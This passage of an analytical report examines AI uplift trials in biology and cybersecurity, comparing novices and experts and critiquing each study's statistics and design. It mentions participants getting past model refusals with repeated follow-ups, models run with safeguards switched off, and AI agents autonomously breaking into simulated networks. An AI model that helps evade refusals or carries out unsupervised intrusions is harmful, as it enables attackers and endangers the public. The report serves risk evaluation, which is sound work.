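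The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. Novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong, though on many questions they got credit only if they picked every correct statement from a list.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 0.051 with the internet and 0.277 with AI, while experts with the internet scored 0.222. The comparison with experts is uneven because novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and experts had only 15 to 30. No experts used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether novices gained more from it than experts would have.

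One of the longer tasks, a virology design problem, comes close to testing the worry about overqualified red teams. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper before they started. Novices without AI scored 0.582 and those with it scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the only one of the eight sets in which the AI group had no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where the models would have helped. If so, the uplift disappeared because the control group had received something a specialist would already know. But this was a single task with about 15 participants, and the instructions accidentally left out part of what the graders were looking for.

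### Novices who did worse than the model

On most of the problem sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. On a test of basic molecular biology techniques, for example, the model scored 0.492 and the novices scored 0.253, so the novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying the model's answers.

Part of the gap may exist because the novices didn't know which model to trust. About half of the assisted novices expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and the researchers could identify the best model only because they had the answer key. Most of the novices (83 percent) tried to check the models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some of the others replaced right answers with wrong ones.

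Novices clearly beat the models on one set, a broad exam of very hard questions, where they scored 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The posted questions may partly explain the novices' lead.

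The participants were also poor judges of their own answers. Novices who said they were completely confident averaged about 45 percent accuracy with AI and 35 percent without it. An attacker who stopped checking answers once they felt completely confident would often be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from automated coding of what participants wrote, which counted anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as not having one. The same coding recorded AI refusals for 22 percent of participants in the control condition, even though they had no AI.

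### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

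The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were separate from one another. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which laboratory supplies they needed. They could try as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

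So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With the rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059, one-sided test for a benefit). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Its odds of success were about 1.8 times those of the internet group, well below the ratio of 4.16 in the written trial.

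Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22. These results are linked, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. Their statistical model accounts for this by using how far each person got in each task. It puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

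Finally, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial does not establish one.

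A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, points the same way. Ten employees spent three days trying to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The second attempts add little evidence, partly because staff helped people who were stuck and partly because the paper gives inconsistent totals for the control group.

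### What the forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The estimate for the internet group could be right, since five successes out of 76 is compatible with a true rate of 12 percent, but the estimate for the AI group was much too high. The forecasters seem mainly to have overestimated what beginners could do with a good model, which is a slightly different error from the curse of knowledge.

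A developer that relies on specialists to predict uplift, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would face the same problem. The Active Site trial replaces such predictions with measurements, at least for these tasks. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, considers the measured baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about how well novices would do unaided. METR researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial.

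How worried we should be also depends on the size of the effect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold effect is well outside the range Hong and colleagues estimated for mid-2025 models.

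### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the laboratory result is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing the work. A user can get instructions from a model for keeping cells free of contamination, but still has to carry them out. This explanation fits the finding that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

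In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, choose a method for joining them and then do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so here too the trouble appeared to be in the laboratory work.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not have worked, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

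The models had often given incorrect advice. Lack of practice with laboratory equipment could not explain mistakes in choosing the pieces, which only required analysing sequences on a computer, so the null result cannot be attributed entirely to poor laboratory skills. Those skills still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41 percent success rate in that group may be too high as an estimate for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

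### Mistakes an expert would have hidden

A molecular biologist given the same bad advice would probably have noticed that the pieces were incompatible and corrected the plan, so the developer would have learned little about how the mistake affects people who can't see it. In the Active Site trial, about half of those who requested materials tried something that could not work.

During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A beginner may spend time looking for the button, while anyone who has used the machine would ignore the instruction.

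Novices had trouble telling good advice from bad both on paper and in the laboratory. They seem to have lost marks on the written tasks by rejecting good advice, while in the laboratory they lost time by following bad advice. This makes it hard to say how a developer should train them. Telling novices to trust the model more would probably have raised their written scores, but it would not have helped those in the laboratory who were already following the wrong plan.

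Some novices also use little of a model's ability. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Hong and colleagues report that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models. An expert tester would be more likely to think of sending a picture and to know what it should show.

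People who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Perhaps the heaviest users were often the ones who were stuck. Getting good help may also depend more on knowing what to ask than on asking a lot. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to recognise wrong answers or think of useful follow-up questions. That is plausible, but the study had no group of experts using AI in the same laboratory for comparison.

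### How novices can make a model look safer

The participants' inexperience with AI may have lowered the measured uplift. All 153 people in the laboratory trial received four hours of training in using language models, which is not much for a tool they would rely on for eight weeks. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants already had experience testing models and writing prompts, so they were probably better prepared. METR points out that such trials measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. We can't tell from a low score which of the two was the limit.

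The participants also differed from real attackers in motivation. Most of the people who answered the written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep working on a hard problem. In the laboratory trial, participants were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions or ask another person for help. A determined attacker would do both, with or without AI, so it is hard to say whether these restrictions raised or lowered the uplift.

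In other ways, the work was easier than an attack would be. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker working alone would have to find premises, buy equipment and avoid attracting attention, and a model might help with those things too.

The most important limitation for choosing participants is that hands-on skill can hide a model's help with everything else. The figures from the DNA assembly task show how. Suppose that success requires a workable plan and then competent work at the bench, and that the two are independent. About 48 percent of the novices who requested materials had a workable plan (29 of 60), and 41 percent of those succeeded:

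0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20

Suppose a better model raises the share of novices with a workable plan to 95 percent but does not improve their bench skill. Their success rate rises to 0.95 × 0.41 ≈ 0.39, a gain of 19 percentage points. With the same advice, a laboratory technician who plans no better than the novices but succeeds at the bench 90 percent of the time improves from 0.48 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43 to 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86. That gain of about 42 points is more than twice the novices' gain.

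The technician's figures are invented, but they illustrate the reverse of the problem with expert panels. A novice may lack something that no model can provide, so a trial would show little uplift however good the model's advice was. People with skills between those of novices and experts could gain more than either group, but these two trials did not study them separately.

### Who counted as a novice

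Zhang and colleagues define novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments". This definition covers both a film graduate and an experienced programmer. They describe their participants as ranging from science students to expert red-teamers, and present this variety as a strength because different kinds of attackers might use models differently.

However, the ten non-scientists answered the written questions while the programmers did the coding and design tasks, so any difference between the groups' results could equally be due to the tasks. The non-scientists also made almost 400 of the trial's roughly 450 attempts, so although the trial covers a wide range of questions, most of its data come from only ten people.

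The coding tasks give limited evidence about participants with expertise in a single domain, since the programmers could write code but didn't know much biology. On one task, those without AI scored 0.167 on average and those with it scored 0.778, the largest gain in the study. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero. These numbers are imprecise because each task had only about 15 participants. The researchers would also have needed non-programmers to try the same task to learn whether programming skill made the gain larger.

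Hong and colleagues defined novices by hands-on practice, excluding anyone with more than two weeks' laboratory experience in the main techniques. But half of the participants were studying or had studied a biological science, about a third came from other sciences and engineering, and 18 percent came from the humanities or elsewhere. Many of them would count as "novices" under OpenAI's threshold, though not in the stricter sense. The Los Alamos participants had never worked in a biology laboratory, but they were employees of a national laboratory and may have had considerable expertise in another field.

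Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some people more than others. They found no clear differences by experience with biology, experience with language models, nonverbal reasoning or the other factors they examined. They do not discuss field of study as a factor. These checks covered only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

Even there, the trial could have found only an enormous difference. The standard error of the overall AI effect on cell culture is:

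SE = √(0.688 × 0.312/77 + 0.553 × 0.447/76) ≈ 0.078

If we split the participants into two equal halves, such as biology students and everyone else, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 15.5 percentage points, twice that of the overall effect. The difference would have to be about 2.8 times that standard error, or 44 points, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If AI had helped one half by 30 points and the other not at all, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

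Active Site could have measured this better by recruiting equal numbers of, say, biology students and engineers and giving them shorter tasks that everyone could attempt. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing the work into segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. In the Active Site trial, participants had to grow cells before they could attempt virus production, so the trial could not show how those who failed to grow cells would have done at virus production. Separate segments would also show where a person's training in another field helps.

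### What has changed since mid-2025

The models in both trials are now well over a year old. METR notes that companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and it proposes running such trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs are fixed, and METR considers it straightforward to add another model once the participants are in place. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models, or one that mixes novices with people who have relevant skills.

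The best evidence on how the result might change comes from Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the transcripts. It found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. Both changes should help novices more than experts, who were already better at spotting mistakes and asking clear questions. But the 2025 trial showed that better answers from a model do not necessarily lead to better results for the person using it.

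In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, the biologists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weaker barrier than people assume, and shouldn't be relied on for security, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They and their colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which helps them judge which skills are necessary but could also lead them to underestimate how hard those skills are to learn, as Hinds's experts did with mobile phones. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, but very few people in either group completed all three central tasks.

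Novices may not be the only people who have trouble applying AI's help at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If trained scientists have the same problem, the weak laboratory result can't be due only to the participants' ignorance of biology.

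As models learn to operate software themselves, the user's knowledge could matter less, or a different kind of knowledge could matter more. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that worked on their own with two specialised biology programs. They added progressively more biological detail to the instructions to imitate users with different amounts of knowledge. The extra detail helped on some tasks, but not reliably, and many models seemed to do worse with it on one task.

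Varying expertise this way is much cheaper than recruiting 153 people, but it changes only what the user tells the model at the start. A real biologist would also notice later if a result made no sense. Still, the models often failed because they mishandled data or had trouble working unsupervised, rather than because they lacked knowledge of biology. A programmer who knew little biology might help more with those problems than a biologist who couldn't program. Lee and colleagues could not check this because their tests had no human users.

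## Cyber trials by skill level

A novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand, however good the model's advice is, but a computer intrusion takes place entirely in software, so a capable enough model could do the whole job. In the largest trial so far to compare skill levels, people used 2025 models mostly as advisers, and the results were inconclusive. Four weeks after publishing those results, RAND reported that newer models could complete the same challenges with almost no human help.

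### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert hackers. The trial is described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, half with AI tools and half in control groups without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

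The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which people attack a deliberately vulnerable system and prove their success by finding hidden text. They covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each with a series of questions, so it could measure how far people got as well as whether they finished and how long they took.

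RAND sorted the participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. These labels vary between studies. In its tests, for example, the AI Security Institute uses "technical non-expert" for someone like a data analyst, who has technical skills but knows little about security.

Sorting people by hacking skill is also imprecise. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* describes a two-day hacking experiment in which holders of the OSCP, a practical hacking certificate, got further than other participants. Scores on a separate skills test correlated only moderately with progress (ρ = 0.344). Misclassifying people makes the tiers look more alike. If a model helps true novices by 20 percentage points and technical people by 5, but a fifth of each tier belongs in the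 other, the measured gains would be 17 and 8 points, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 9.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, and that there was only limited evidence that novices gained more than technical participants.

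### Why an 18-point gain could be chance

A rough calculation shows how little 157 people can establish once they are divided by tier. Suppose there were two equal tiers and everyone attempted the easiest chain. Each tier would then have about 39 people with AI and 39 without. If around half of them finished, the standard error of the uplift in one tier would be:

SE = √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.113

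The novices' gain of 18 points is about 1.6 times its standard error, and statistical significance usually requires about twice. The standard error would be smaller if success rates were far from 50 percent, and larger if there were more tiers or if some people skipped the chain.

The comparison between tiers is weaker still. The novices gained 13 points more than the technical participants, but the standard error of that difference is about 16 points. If AI helped both tiers equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 40 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, RAND could have needed about 460 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,800 in all.

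Almost everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, which limits how much the AI could have helped people finish them. The crimson cells' low scores set a similar limit in RAND's earlier trial. But the results on the harder chains provide no evidence about which tier would gain more from models good enough for some people to succeed.

Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI allowed some weaker novices to finish, they were probably slow, which would have lowered the AI group's average speed. AI could then make a given novice more than 2.2 times as fast.

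Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up questions. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards, as it did in its 2023 trial.

### Help with getting started

For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think it came from some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices learning through similar exercises, also found that AI lowered barriers to entry, partly by giving participants a structured way to begin.

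Help with an early stage can barely show up in the completion rate. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of passing the first stage, from 30 to 60 percent, but doesn't affect the 20 percent chance of finishing from there. The chance of completing the chain rises from 6 to 12 percent. Twice as many people reach the second stage, but a trial with 39 people per group would have only about two or three extra completions on average.

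An expert panel would miss most of this effect, since experts already know how to begin a task in their own field and don't need encouragement to continue. Outside a trial, easier entry could also lead more people to attempt attacks, which a trial can't measure when its organisers recruit the participants and assign the task. In Clymer and colleagues' formula for expected harm, such a trial estimates the chance of success but not the number of attempts. RAND's recommendations do address the risk of more attempts, advising AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

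### Other comparisons of stronger and weaker hackers

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an earlier cyber trial by Meta that did include experts. Meta divided 62 of its staff into 31 experts and 31 novices based on their experience in offensive security. Everyone attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group showed significant uplift.

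Each person in Meta's trial attempted one challenge without the model and then another with it, so chance differences in hacking skill between groups couldn't skew the comparison. But because everyone used the model second, practice on the first challenge could have made the model look useful, while tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden its help. Meta could have separated these effects by giving half of each group the model first.

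*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found clearer evidence that AI helps beginners. The study was about "script kiddies", low-skill attackers who rely on other people's code. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got 0.88 of a step further on average with code from mid-2025 models than with the internet alone (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers treated each task as a separate small experiment and combined the eight results, the difference was no longer significant. A randomly chosen assisted participant would have beaten an unassisted one 59 percent of the time (interval 46 to 72 percent).

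The weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean if the researchers ranked people by their unassisted scores, since people who score low partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next attempt. All the participants were novices, so the result describes differences within one level of skill.

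A much larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on 120 teams that used AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) and 958 teams that did not. About 73 percent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. According to Hack The Box, it narrowed to a factor of 1.69 among the top 5 percent, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32.

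Yet IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes weaker outcomes for the less skilled teams. Both accounts can be right if they use different measures, since an agent may help a weak team solve more challenges without making it faster. The evidence on skill is poor in any case. Teams chose whether to enter as AI teams, and people who can set up an agent for a hacking contest probably differ from those who can't. A team's rank also reflects whatever help it had, so the members of a lower-ranked team didn't necessarily know less at the start.

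RAND, Che and colleagues, and the contest organisers all found signs that AI helps weaker hackers more, the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's biology trial. No single result is strong, but together they make it more likely than not that 2025 models partly substituted for hacking skill, at least on the easier tasks.

### Agents that did the challenges themselves

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried the same challenges with AI agents and reported the results on 25 June in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They used Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer.

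The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and almost none finished the harder challenges, even with the chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues gave the agents plain instructions that required no meaningful knowledge of security to write, and intervened only when processes stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

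That conclusion is probably right, though no novices tested it. The researchers gave the instructions themselves and may have misjudged what a beginner would think to type. A novice might also wait for hours on a frozen process. The time and cost figures may be slightly too low, because one model built on progress that another model had left on the target system. But these problems are unlikely to reverse the result, because the gap between almost total failure in eight hours and success in one hour is so large.

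The comparison does not show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act. Some evidence suggests that using the 2025 models through chatbots limited what people could get from them. That year, the AI Security Institute first tested a model that could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. RAND's participants did not get that level of performance from their chatbots. Zhang and colleagues' biology novices likewise scored lower than the best model did by itself.

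Models have kept improving since. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

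### Choosing participants when an agent does the task

If an agent completes a task with probability *q* whoever is using it, and a person would complete it unaided with probability *p*, then:

uplift = *q* − *p*

Suppose *q* is 0.9. A novice whose unaided chance of success is 0.02 gains 0.88, while an expert whose unaided chance is 0.70 gains 0.20. A developer that measured uplift only on experts would understate the danger much more than it would have when models only gave advice.

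The mistake is also easier to avoid, because the developer can estimate *q* by running the agent with simple instructions, as Sperisen and colleagues did, and needs people only to estimate *p*. It no longer has to find people at every skill level to use the model, provided that their knowledge makes no difference. The developer could check that easily by having a few novices operate the agent.

An attacker's money may come to matter more than their knowledge. In the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit on the text a model could process per attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources, which is too vague for a trial of assisted humans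 but fits an agent better.

Trials of assisted humans also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, more than nine months before RAND published its results. At the faster rate, models could complete tasks about four times as long by the time of publication.

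The results from RAND's control groups should stay valid longer, because people without AI are unlikely to have become much better at hacking in a year. A developer could reuse them as estimates of *p* when it tests new agents on the same challenges. It would lose random assignment, but small differences between the groups hardly matter when the agents nearly always succeed and the people nearly always fail. Keeping the challenges secret would be more important, since a model that had seen the solutions during training would get a misleadingly high *q*.

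### What still depends on the user

These tests measure *q* on tasks that somebody has already chosen and defined, but a real attacker has to choose a target. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security company Irregular, describes models that solved nine of ten challenges but struggled to tell what mattered from what merely looked interesting. Irregular suggests that hidden flags suit AI well because they provide a clear end point, and that real work would involve more false leads. Its page is undated, and the Zero Energy result suggests that newer models are better at finding their own way through a network, although the institute still chose the network.

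With the flag, the agent and anyone watching it can also check whether the attack has worked. Without one, the user may have to notice that an agent has gone in the wrong direction or falsely reported success. Hack The Box warns that entry-level users can lack the knowledge to check an AI's output. In RAND's follow-up, the only human contribution was restarting stuck processes, which takes little skill, but the researchers could check each result against the flag.

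The user's judgement could matter more when defenders are trying to detect and stop the attack. An experienced intruder might recognise the signs of detection and change plans, whereas a beginner might let the agent continue. But an agent might also learn to recognise those signs and change plans itself. None of RAND's challenges included defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should. Such a test would be expensive, and its result would depend on how good the defenders were, but it would be a good opportunity to include participants of different skill levels again.

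Finally, the attacker has to use the access or data. Stolen records are worth little to a thief who can't sell them, and a saboteur has to know which system is worth disrupting. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that developers should also study whether attackers would adopt a model and how much harm they could do with it. In their case study, models usually complied with requests for help but were only moderately accurate.

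Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the rise to faster and cheaper exploitation of familiar weaknesses, rather than to any new capability.

### From one field to several

A cyber trial can provide one number for an attack that crosses fields, namely the chance of completing the intrusion. In the earlier three-step example, trained people completed a step with probability 0.8 and untrained people with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent now completes the intrusion with probability 0.9 for anyone, but doesn't help with the biology or the finance:

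| Who attacks | Without the agent | With the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel covering all three fields | 0.512 | 0.576 | 0.064 |
| Biologist and finance specialist | 0.064 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| Biologist alone | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| Hacker alone | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The biologist and the finance specialist gain eight times as much as the full panel, while the hacker gains almost nothing. A cyber trial with professional hackers would record only the change from 0.8 to 0.9, while one with computing novices would record the change from 0.1 to 0.9. The novices' result is the right figure for the biologist if the biologist uses the agent as well as they did.

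The multiplication assumes that the intrusion produces what the next step needs, which participants in a capture-the-flag exercise don't have to check. A biologist might direct an agent better than a hacker would because they know which file to look for, or might send it to the wrong system and never realise. RAND's novices had no purpose beyond the challenge, so their results can't show which is more likely. The figures also can't be used to estimate success at the biology step, where someone may still need to do laboratory work.

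Among the AI Security Institute's own tests, Cooling Tower came closer to an attack across fields. It is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed it. The institute later announced that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both Cooling Tower and the 32-step attack on a corporate network. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with industrial equipment no longer reliably stops a model, but the simulation had a fixed goal and no human participants. The institute could test how much such a model would help an attacker with expertise in one field by recruiting engineers who know the plant but not computer intrusion, and letting them decide what to attack.

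## Anthropic's 2026 expert panels and trials with non-specialist scientists

Anthropic has given the same AI models to leading specialists in biology and chemistry and to scientists with no background in weapons. It reports the results in system cards, which it publishes with new models. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.1 (September) all cover chemical and biological weapons. Most of the non-specialists had PhDs in biology or chemistry, so these exercises provide little evidence about novices. The participants generally used helpful-only models, which are versions with refusals removed, so safeguards hindered them much less than in RAND's 2023 trial. All the work was on paper, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

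### What a rating of 2 means

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic guided more than a dozen specialists through planning a catastrophic attack with the model's help. The biological scenarios had to be far worse than COVID-19, and the chemical ones had to cause more than 3,000 casualties. Each specialist scored the feasibility of the plan from 0 to 3 and the model's uplift from 0 to 4:

| Uplift | What the model's help is like |
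|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, as from a junior specialist with a year or two of experience |
| 2 | Specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains" |
| 3 | Consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare, crucial insights, as from a world-leading expert |

The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave the model a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model has reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with a basic technical background. The equivalent sign for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, is a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three experts.

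Level 2 covers two different kinds of help. A virologist could reasonably give the model a 2 for saving a week of reading, or for supplying part of the plan that they could never have written alone. Only the second kind of help suggests that the model could supply expertise in a field the attacker doesn't know, and readers can't tell from the median which kind the panel had in mind. Anthropic could easily find out by asking separately about time saved and gaps filled.

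The scale also grades help by how expert an adviser it resembles rather than by how much difference it makes. A virologist might be stuck without sound advice on buying equipment, even though any experienced purchasing manager could give it. In the earlier three-step example, the model greatly improved the single-domain attacker's chances without matching a specialist at any step, so a panel could fairly give it no 4s.

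The biology ratings have barely changed since April. Anthropic reports that the median rating for Mythos 5.1 was again 2, and that biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Yet Anthropic believes each model was more capable than the last. The scale may be too coarse to show the improvement, or experts may expect more of each new model.

Chemists gave higher ratings but disagreed more. They rated Mythos 5 at or near the level of a knowledgeable specialist. Two of the three who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a similar rating, but the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0.

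### Plans that the specialists marked themselves

Anthropic relied mainly on the uplift ratings, but it also took the plans themselves as support for its view that the model multiplies existing skill. Non-specialists using Mythos Preview never produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while specialists consistently produced largely feasible ones.

The contrast only weakly supports that view, because it would appear even if the model helped neither group. To show that the model had multiplied the specialists' skill, Anthropic would have needed to test what they could do without it. RAND's crimson cells also lacked this comparison.

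The grading also differed, with specialists judging the feasibility of their own plans and outside experts grading the plans in the non-specialists' trial. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again describes the specialists' scenarios as "self-graded". Outside graders might have found critical gaps in the specialists' plans too.

### Advice that the user cannot check

Several of the Mythos Preview specialists had the impression that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that users may simply miss its mistakes outside their own field.

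Suppose that the model's advice is right for 80 percent of steps in every field. A specialist catches and corrects three-quarters of its mistakes in their own field, but only a fifth of its mistakes in another field:

| | Own field | Another field |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is right | 80% | 80% |
| Advice that looks right to the user | 85% | 96% |
| Steps that are right after the user's corrections | 95% | 84% |

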